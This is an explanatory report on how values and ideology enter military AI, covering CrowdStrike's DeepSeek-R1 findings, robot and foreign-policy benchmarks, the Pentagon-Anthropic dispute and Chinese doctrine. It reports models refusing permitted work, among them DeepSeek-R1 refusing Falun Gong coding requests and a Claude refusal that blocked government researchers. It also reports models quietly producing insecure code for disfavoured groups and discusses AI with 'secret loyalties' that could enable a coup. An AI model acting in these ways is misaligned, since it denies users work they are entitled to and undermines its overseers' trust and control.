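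Without such descriptions, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for prompts that mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

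The design gives 250 answers for each description, so the Tibetan figure means about 68 flawed answers instead of the expected 48. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large in a few of 121 comparisons. It is therefore more persuasive that several politically related descriptions shifted the result in the same direction than that the Tibetan one did. Another language model graded the code. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 answers that a human also scored, which is accurate enough to detect a trend, but its errors could distort a small difference if they were not random.

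In a larger example, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a website for a Uyghur community. The model produced a working site with a sign-up form and a page for managing accounts, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the management page and see users' data. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. When CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website instead, the results had some flaws too, but they were far milder.

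DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models in the test almost always complied. In some cases, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a full plan for the task in its visible reasoning and then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model, without the filters DeepSeek applies on its own service, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

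These results show a political association affecting a practical task, but CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain why. It doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write unsafe code for particular groups. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have linked certain names with bad qualities and so affected unrelated work.

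Independent repetition would strengthen the case, especially because CrowdStrike sells security products. The OECD's incident record, *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), describes an earlier experiment by the same company, and Uren's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025) comments on the November results, so neither is a separate test. CrowdStrike also found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, which suggests that developers who copy a model's abilities can also copy its biases.

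### Robots and foreign-policy advice

A language model that controls a robot is closer to using physical force than one that only produces text. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested language models on tasks that a robot might perform around people, including rescue, help in the home and deciding how close to stand. They used an established design in which the robot has a fixed list of possible actions and the language model estimates how much each would help with the task. A prejudice in the model can therefore change which action it rates highest.

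The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "european" or "able-bodied". The researchers also gave the models harmful instructions in everyday language, and every model failed the safety tests. Among other things, the models accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids. The experiment assessed the models' outputs, not how often a complete robot, with its own sensors and safety limits, would injure anyone.

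These biases were accidental, and labelling someone untrustworthy is not the same as following a doctrine. But the experiment shows one way that a word for someone's identity could change how a machine treats them. The models also accepted some obviously unlawful requests, which general safety training had not taught them to refuse. This is a separate problem for anyone who wants to build restraint into a weapon.

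*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) examines decisions about whether to use force at all. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state rejects a border treaty and must either accept the existing border or send troops into the disputed area. The researchers varied the countries in these scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, which they gave to seven models.

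In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, when the only options were to use force or not, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and the smallest Llama 3.1 model about 45%. Differences between models were smaller on cooperation, intervention and alliances, and were statistically significant only for escalation.

Advice also varied by the country receiving it. Three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the small Llama, recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time in the two-option scenarios, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern largely held when Jensen and colleagues used only the scenarios common to all five countries.

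Developers' national loyalty does not explain this well, since Qwen2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was among the models most likely to recommend force to Britain and America. Jensen and colleagues suspect that training data played a part, possibly by associating certain kinds of government with certain behaviour. The training data may simply contain more accounts of American and British military action. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show which model gave the best advice.

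The range of permitted answers mattered here too. Gemini often recommended force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but when the researchers added threatening force as a middle option, it usually recommended the threat. A headquarters could therefore get more aggressive advice by leaving out a middle option, without changing the model's training.

The team has since added the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 to the benchmark, and CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* announced the results in April 2025. The conference version by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, places DeepSeek V3 with the more escalatory models. All eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia, according to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*. The same team has therefore found the country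 pattern in one more model. The pattern may not hold for the models that armed forces would buy today, because all eight date from 2024 and developers have replaced them several times since.

### Setting values on purpose

An unplanned ideological leaning in a model is of little use to a government that wants the model to follow its doctrine. The government needs to choose the values, and the model has to apply them in situations nobody foresaw.

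Fine-tuning has produced the most encouraging result. Mazeika and colleagues tried to give a small Llama model the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. To simulate the assembly, they had a larger model answer each question as six Americans with different backgrounds drawn from census data. They trained the small model on 10,196 of these questions and tested it on 2,550 others. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its left-leaning bias on American policy visibly shrank.

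The same procedure would work with party officials in place of citizens. But after training, the model's answers still conflicted with its assigned values on almost one in ten test questions, and the test was fairly easy. The training and test questions all paired outcomes from the same pool of 373. Each outcome appeared in about 68 pairs on average, so the training data almost certainly included nearly every test outcome, in a different pair.

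The model's behaviour also followed the new values only loosely. In open-ended questions, it named the option with its own highest score 30.0% of the time after training, down from 36.6% before. A developer who checked only the multiple-choice answers would have overestimated how much the new values affected the model's behaviour.

Instructions are quicker to change, but they gave worse results when Khan and colleagues used them to make models answer like people from each of 15 countries. With an ordinary instruction, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A prompt that software had optimised using real survey answers reduced this to about twice as far, so a survey of people in the wrong country would still have been a better guide than the model.

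In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company removed the posts and dropped that instruction. In its public apology, it blamed an update to the software around the model, not the underlying language model. It said the update had included old instructions and had been active for 16 hours. If that account is right, the episode is good evidence that a few lines of instructions can abruptly shift a model's politics, and that the people who write them may not get the politics they wanted.

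DeepSeek-R1 offers a similar lesson for the loyalty rule. If it was deliberately trained to refuse to help Falun Gong, the training worked less than half the time. If CrowdStrike's explanation of the insecure code is correct, the training also made the model worse at work unrelated to politics. If a military trained a model to distrust one group, the model might also misjudge routine requests that mention the group, such as a request to plan a medical evacuation.

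### Narrow image classifiers

Many of these effects need language. A classifier that sorts camera images into "tank", "lorry" and "neither" cannot process the word "Tibet", follow an instruction to be politically incorrect or choose between Americans and Japanese. The exchange rates measured in GPT-4o are therefore no reason to expect the same ratios in a guided bomb. A doctrine could still shape the bomb's categories, training images or thresholds.

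However, systems that don't use language can also be biased in how they recognise people. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which the person detectors used in social robots were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A weapon that held fire whenever it detected a civilian would put the people it missed at greater risk. This kind of error doesn't require anyone to hold a political belief, and a better set of training images may reduce it.

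Some vision systems fall between a narrow classifier and a language model. CLIP, which Azeem and colleagues discuss, matches images with written descriptions. In an earlier study by Hundt, a robot using CLIP identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races, and chose women as "doctors" less often than it chose men. Users could also ask the robot to find a "criminal", although nothing in a photograph of a face shows whether someone has committed a crime. A narrow classifier can use only the categories its developers gave it, but with a system like CLIP, an operator could type in the name of a sect or a party after delivery, and the software would return the people who best matched its learned stereotype.

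## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show?

In 2026 the United States military began removing the Claude AI models, made by the American company Anthropic, from its systems, partly because officials objected to the values trained into them. Both sides assumed that a model's values can affect what it does, and a federal appeals court accepted that those values could pose a security risk. But Claude is a general-purpose language model, and the dispute did not concern a weapon with an ideology built into it.

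### Official rules against ideology in AI

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to stop the federal government from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a White House fact sheet on a later measure. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took up the same theme on 9 January 2026 in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department.

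Hegseth wrote that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with their ability to give objectively truthful answers. He said that diversity, equity and inclusion and "social ideology" had no place in the department, but he did not define ideological tuning. He gave officials 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a main criterion for buying models. The memorandum does not explain how to measure objectivity, and it does not require anyone to publish the benchmarks.

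Officials could check a model's factual answers against evidence, but its advice on whether to use force would be harder to check because CSIS's benchmark of foreign-policy decisions has no correct answers.

Hegseth also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a supplier's terms on what customers may not do with a product. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts within 180 days. The memorandum made two demands, one about how models behave and one about what the military may do with them, and both became part of the argument with Anthropic.

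### The two limits Anthropic kept

The most detailed account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

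Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed some activities that its commercial policy restricted, including offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove every restriction before a new deployment. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

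Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for three months. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

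### The designation

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the firm a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives" and announced the designation. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized this order.

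Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" controlled by a hostile party, possibly with "hidden biases or backdoors". But on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

On 12 March Michael explained the designation on CNBC. According to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*, he said that Claude came with a "different policy preference" built in and would "pollute" what the military buys. He pointed to the model constitution that Anthropic uses in training and said that soldiers could end up with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor, ineffective protection". He denied that the designation was a punishment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was the first American company to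 receive it, and the government normally reserves it for foreign adversaries.

A different contract would not have resolved the objection Michael raised on CNBC. If Claude's training had given it a policy preference, Anthropic's accepting "any lawful use" would not have removed it.

### Two courts, two statutes

The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged the decisions in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that the law covers covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary. She also found that officials had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising them, violating its constitutional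 right to free speech.

The government's technical argument changed during the case. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what military users ask. The government did not dispute this, but argued instead that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect "its moral and policy judgments".

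Lin was unconvinced. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model with prompts that mimic real tasks before approving it. The government offered no evidence that those tests would miss such a change, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found tampering.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. Its case arose under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person" and does not mention an adversary. According to *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a legal analysis on Mondaq, the majority concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because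 Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

The majority did not require proof of malice. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently. The appeals judges could accept all this and still consider the refusals relevant, since a model can fail its users without anyone intending it. The episode is reasonable evidence that safety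 training can obstruct legitimate government work, but weaker evidence that it would do so in Claude Gov, which has fewer restrictions.

The appeals judges also relied on a report that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. According to the California record, an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised questions with a software vendor about a use of Claude, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

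The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour. Its ruling therefore allows officials to act on a prediction about Claude's values, although the judges did not find that those values had ever disrupted a military operation.

### The position in late 2026

The Pentagon found other suppliers while the cases continued. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks, according to the White House. In June Trump signed a national security memorandum directing agencies to make sure no outside entity can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system the armed forces depend on. The memorandum also calls for models from several suppliers and an updated directive on autonomous weapons.

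The rule on modifications covers changes to a system already in use. It would not remove a preference that a model acquired during training, which was the risk the government emphasised in court.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Law360). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

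Michael said on CNBC the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two sides had not yet announced a settlement. The exclusion that the appeals court upheld remained in force, while Lin's injunction blocked the broader measures.

### The government's argument

The government's main argument is about democratic authority. Voters elect the president, who appoints the people who run the armed forces, and Congress can limit what they do. A supplier's executives don't answer to voters, so if their company forbids a use of force that the law allows, it has made military policy for the whole country without that authority. In a post quoted by MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and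 the department, "not a tech company".

As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the company's limits. If so, a commander in the middle of an operation might have to wait for a company's permission.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product that is critical to a mission. Thayer made the statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position.

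The second argument is about the safety of troops. A preference trained into a language model may stay hidden until an unusual situation brings it out. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If a model refuses to help during a battle, the soldiers relying on it are in the same danger whether its developers meant to sabotage them or wanted to prevent harm.

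CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts, which gives this concern some support. But the concern applies to every supplier. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government saw Anthropic as different because officials no longer trusted the company.

Hegseth's own strategy also makes hidden preferences harder to catch. He wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves testers little time to look for rare failures. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

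### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic argued that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He told Michael in January that Anthropic based its proposed restrictions on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not trying to second-guess military expertise. A manufacturer would be expected to give a similar warning if it knew a part would crack under a certain load.

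Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly on the grounds of rights. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still threaten Americans' freedoms. It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

Anthropic denied that it wanted a veto. Amodei said that the military makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to particular operations. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, the government could have declined the contract and bought a different model without labelling the company a security threat. That view has some support, since the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation. After the talks collapsed, it also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited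 by Freedom Bunker.

Seventeen former national security officials backed the request for a rehearing. They warned that developers could not promise to make their products safe "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The reliability argument for the ban would no longer hold if tests showed that a later Claude model could select targets as accurately as trained soldiers. Anthropic also had moral reasons. It said that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and Amodei said that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The government can fairly answer that if surveillance law is out of date, Congress should change it. Anthropic replies that, until Congress does, it need not sell a product for a use it considers wrong.

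### Contract terms and trained behaviour

Public statements on both sides often treated Claude's contract and its training as one issue. They work very differently.

| | Usage policy | Trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A promise by the customer | A tendency that the model acquired in training |
| How a buyer can find it | Read the contract | Test the model, which may miss rare cases |
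| If the military asks for a forbidden task | The model may do it anyway, in breach of contract | The model may refuse or do the task badly |
| How to remove it | Change the contract | Retrain the model or replace it |

Anthropic's two limits were in its usage policy. Lin's order calls this policy "purely contractual", because the company could not technically enforce it or see how the military used Claude. If an officer had asked Claude Gov to help with a prohibited task, the contract would not have stopped the model from helping. The order does not report any test of whether the model itself would have refused.

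The government treated the contract dispute as evidence about the training, reasoning that a company willing to reject a major customer's terms on principle might also train that principle into its models. Lin called this an "inferential leap" from open disagreement to secret sabotage. The inference is stronger without the claim of sabotage, since Anthropic openly trains Claude on a written set of values. But officials would still need to show that those values interfere with military tasks, and tests of Claude Gov could provide more direct evidence of that than the company's negotiating position does.

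A government could remove a supplier's contractual ban on targeting a political party by signing a different contract, but if the supplier had trained the model to refuse such targeting, the government would have to retrain it or find another model. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the law would help officials who wanted to exclude a model for such a refusal, although the court did not consider such a case.

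### Each side's values as ideology

Officials called Anthropic's limits ideological, and Anthropic could make a similar complaint about its treatment. In an internal memo published in March by the news site The Information, Amodei reportedly wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured the company because it supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. The Decoder compared the administration's rules on "woke AI" with the Chinese government's efforts to control AI models politically.

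Neither of Anthropic's limits is ideological in the narrow sense of making force depend on people's beliefs or allegiance. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare applies whoever the enemy is, and the surveillance ban does not concern force at all. The warfare ban most resembles the restraint rule about places of worship, since people can support it for different reasons, and a religious argument for it does not make the ban itself religious. Amodei defended it mainly by citing reliability. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Catholic theologians urged the court to rehear the case and argued that the company's position conforms with Catholic teaching.

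The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term does not select anyone as a target, so it is not an ideological rule either. It does reflect a view that the government, not the supplier, should decide which uses are acceptable, because the only limit it leaves is the law as the government interprets it. If a government's lawyers approved a version of the loyalty rule, a contract with this term would give the supplier no ground to object.

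In its fact sheet, the White House promises that American national security agencies will never use AI to "embed ideological bias" against the American people. The promise does not clearly cover people in other countries, where American forces would be most likely to use an autonomous weapon.

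## Why might states want weapons that carry a doctrine, and why might they avoid them?

A government that fears its own army has the strongest motive for building ideology into weapons. Governments might also want such weapons to replace soldiers who would refuse to fire, to hunt a group they persecute, or to please their supporters. But they could pursue most of these aims with ordinary weapons and orders, and an ideological rule would usually make a weapon less useful against a foreign enemy. China is a good test of whether these motives lead to actual weapons, because a political party commands its army. Chinese military authors have published a great deal about AI, but none of the writing discussed below describes a weapon that carries Party doctrine.

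### Protection against a coup

Political scientists use the term "coup-proofing" for the steps rulers take to stop their officers from overthrowing them. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) argues that some authoritarian armies fight well and others badly because of how they promote officers, train troops, arrange command and manage information. A ruler who expects a coup might promote loyal officers over competent ones, restrict large exercises, keep decisions at the top and discourage units from talking to each other. These measures make plotting harder but waste much of the army's fighting strength.

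Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, found another drawback in data on authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011. Rulers often guard against coups by letting the regular army decline while keeping well-armed special units to protect themselves. Heavily coup-proofed regimes were considerably more likely to face civil war, but only when the risk of a coup was high. Powell's explanation is that a ruler who fears a coup hesitates to send these units against rebels.

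Weapons with the loyalty rule might solve part of this problem. A ruler could station armed drones around the capital and send his human guards to fight. Drones do not form factions or resent a missed promotion, and a rebellious colonel could not use them without valid credentials. This is an inference from Talmadge's and Powell's work on human armies. One old fault would remain, because the rule would favor commanders the party trusts, and they are not always the ones who fight well.

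In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has until now needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. AI systems able to do those people's work could remove that obstacle. Some systems might openly serve a leader. Others might have "secret loyalties", meaning they appear to serve their official users but covertly advance someone else's interests.

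A president could order weapons that are openly built to obey him, but a general or an engineer could secretly make them loyal to himself during development, and the president might not find out until the weapons attacked him. The loyalty rule would therefore shift some of a ruler's dependence from his officers to his programmers. Nobody has publicly documented a military system with a secret loyalty, so this remains a forecast.

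### Troops who might refuse to fire

In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him and used force anyway. A leader cannot always count on finding a willing replacement, and even a short delay could give a protest movement time to grow.

If a government used autonomous weapons against a crowd, far fewer people would have to agree to the killing, and those who did would not have to watch it. This is a reason to want autonomy but not a doctrine, because the weapon could attack any crowd an authorised operator selects. A doctrine would become useful only if the government wanted the weapon to spare its own supporters in the same streets, and the weapon would then need some way to recognise them.

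This motive does strengthen the case for the loyalty rule, because if ten operators can do the work of a division, a ruler needs to be much surer of their loyalty.

### Persecution and public approval

A government that persecutes a group might want the allegiance rule so that it could kill on a large scale without recruiting thousands of killers. Software can compare a whole population with a list of names or a set of proxies, and weapons could attack the matches. Officials might also hope to blame the deaths on a technical error.

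Public approval is a more likely motive for the restraint rule. A devout government could please many of its voters by announcing that its weapons never disturb prayers. Pete Hegseth's attack on "ideological tuning" in American military AI was partly an appeal of this kind, since it repeated a theme his president was already using in domestic politics. Because voters cannot inspect a weapon's software, the government would get most of the benefit from the announcement, whether or not engineers ever added the rule. It would lose that benefit the first time one of its weapons hit a full mosque or church.

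### Party control and AI in China

The Chinese Communist Party directly controls the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* describes how strictly the army enforces this control. A team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing gave an AI system supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA, but kept it in the laboratory. The newspaper cites the principle that "The Party commands the gun", under which authority rests with the Central Military Commission, the Party's highest military body.

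The Party's demand for absolute control gives it a reason to distrust autonomy altogether. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, describes the PLA's main difficulty as getting the benefits of autonomous systems while preserving that control. An operator must at some point hand control to the software, and Metcalf says PLA doctrine at the time did not accept this. Building Party doctrine into a weapon would not remove the problem, because the software would still decide how to apply the doctrine.

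China requires some AI systems to follow political values. Article 4 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, requires providers and users to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system. It also requires developers to prevent discrimination by race, ethnicity, faith, nationality and several other characteristics when they design algorithms and select training data, but political opinion is not one of the listed characteristics.

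These rules do not apply to weapons, because Article 2 limits them to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A targeting system does not serve the public, and a classifier that recognises tanks does not generate content. If the rules did apply, Article 4 would support an objection to the weighting rule, which discriminates by faith, but it would give less support to an objection to the allegiance rule.

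Political values could still reach military software indirectly, if the armed forces adapted a civilian model that had learned them. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2024), engineers at a university of the People's Armed Police, the internal security force, raise a version of this problem in *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology*. They warn that civilian base models learn mostly from public data and that the values these models express remain a risk. They want developers to align a model's values before the military relies on it, and to check its output regularly for unsafe content and unwanted leanings.

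Gao and colleagues do not specify which values they mean. They discuss values alongside leaks of secret data and false answers, and they treat how to define a good preference in a military setting as an open question. A developer who wanted to encode Party doctrine would have to answer it first. The team's system, Aiwu, is a virtual staff officer that plans tasks and answers questions. Their two worked examples are keeping an enemy force out of a region and rescuing people after an earthquake.

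The political uses described in their article involve generating text. They describe flooding the internet with text that carries hidden political leanings. In the earthquake example, the model drafts material about the bond between the army and the people for rescuers to take from house to house. They do not suggest selecting targets by political belief.

A Chinese military model may carry values from a foreign model it was built on. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that researchers in China built a military model called ChatBIT from Llama, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. ChatBIT did well in demonstrations of intelligence work and mission support. Anyone who starts from a foreign model has a practical reason to check its values, and could do so either to remove an unwanted leaning or to add a doctrine.

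### The Party's absence from PLA writing on AI

PLA authors treat military ethics as a political subject under the Party's guidance, so Metcalf expected their work on AI ethics to mention Party considerations. None of the sources he reviewed did. In a 2021 debate in the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, an author named Hong argued that humans must keep the "right to fire". Hong based this argument on the law of war and civilian deaths from American drone strikes, not on Party doctrine.

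Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, checked the same newspaper on a much larger scale. He searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and selected about 57,000 on AI, command or Party control. The number of articles stating that a human commander keeps final authority over AI-supported operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. In these articles, operational arguments for human command, such as battlefield responsibility, appeared more than 20 times as often as mentions of Party control.

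Lim counted keywords and did not interpret each article, and he warns that an argument in professional language can still serve a political purpose. Nothing appears in the PLA Daily without official approval, so its articles show what the army is willing to say in public. Metcalf adds that the army keeps its specific plans for new technology secret and that its authors often make a point indirectly by summarising Western research. The absence of doctrine from PLA writing is therefore good evidence that PLA authors are not openly campaigning for ideological weapons, but much weaker evidence about what a secret programme might contain.

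The Party's leaders have a motive to control their commanders. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two of the country's most senior generals. That left only one of the six members whom Xi Jinping had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Lim cites research by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of PLA procurement requests and concluded that China's leaders may turn to AI advice partly because they do not fully trust the chain of command. The leaders' concern is partly about competence, since the researchers describe a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. An AI adviser bought to make up for poor officers would need good military judgement, which Party doctrine would not supply.

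China's diplomatic position leaves some room for weapons that carry a doctrine. In a 2021 position paper that Metcalf quotes, China told other CCW members that countries should follow "national or regional ethical norms" when they develop and use weapons with AI. The same paper calls for compliance with IHL. The reference to ethical norms could cover Party values, but it could equally cover a national limit on civilian harm.

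### Russia and Iran

Russia and Iran also use ideology to shape their armed forces, though the known methods apply to people, not weapons. Russia's defence ministry set up a directorate for military-political work in 2018, reviving a Soviet practice. Article 144 of Iran's constitution requires the army to be Islamic and to recruit people who believe in the aims of the revolution. If Iran limited a weapon's credentials to officers who met that requirement, the result would be close to the loyalty rule.

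No publicly known official statement from either government proposes encoding a political or religious doctrine in a weapon. In its 2024 submission to the United Nations, Russia argued that there were no convincing grounds for new restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons. This position would leave Russia freer to build weapons that carry a doctrine, but many governments oppose new restrictions for ordinary military reasons.

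### Costs in battle

The allegiance rule would waste weapons on people who pose no military threat. Suppose a region has 100,000 adults, of whom 5,000 belong to a banned party, and 200 of those members are the only fighters. Even a perfect membership list would contain 24 non-fighters for every fighter. A weapon without a list might rely on a proxy that flags 90% of members, fighters included, and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 4,500 members and 4,750 other people. Only about 180 of those 9,250 people, or roughly 2%, would be fighters.

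Political pressure can also spoil the intelligence that a system learns from. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will tell the leadership what it wants to hear, and that software built on their reports will repeat the falsehoods. New Chinese military regulations at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that units falsify reports. Officers who had to prove their vigilance by finding enemies of the party would have a similar reason to report too many. The damage would be greatest in planning software and target lists, which depend much more on officers' reports than a model trained on sensor images does.

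A model can also distort the facts by itself. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the PLA Daily called for action against AI systems that alter facts to suit their users' biases. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* lists political risk and bias, poor reliability, and a lack of trustworthy data among the obstacles to AI-supported command in China. A military that already worries about sycophantic AI has good reason not to give it a doctrine, because the system might alter facts to fit the doctrine too.

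An enemy who learned an encoded rule could exploit it. Under the restraint rule, the enemy could move rocket launchers next to a mosque shortly before prayers. Under the weighting rule, it could hide the launchers among people whose deaths the software counts in full. The loyalty rule would make credentials worth stealing, and if the weapon recognised protected party buildings by an emblem, the enemy could paint that emblem on its own buildings. Ordinary weapons also have predictable limits that enemies exploit, but an ideological rule adds more without helping the weapon find military targets.

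These weapons could also cause trouble with allies. In a coalition, one country's intelligence often supports another country's strikes, and a partner that discovered the weighting rule would have to ask whether its information was helping to kill people whose lives the software gave less weight. Many of the partner's own citizens might share those people's faith. A weapon with the loyalty rule could not take orders from an allied officer unless the ruling party approved that officer, which would be awkward in a joint headquarters. Export customers would have the same objection, so a manufacturer would probably have to sell a version without the rule.

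Political doctrine can also change faster than software in the field. By the end of January 2026, the Party had removed most of the men who were members of the Central Military Commission in 2022, so a weapon programmed in 2022 to obey the members by name would have had a mostly outdated list. A government could cancel credentials remotely, but the weapon would then need a communications link, which an enemy could jam. A munition in storage or a drone under water might still accept orders from an officer who had lost his post weeks earlier.

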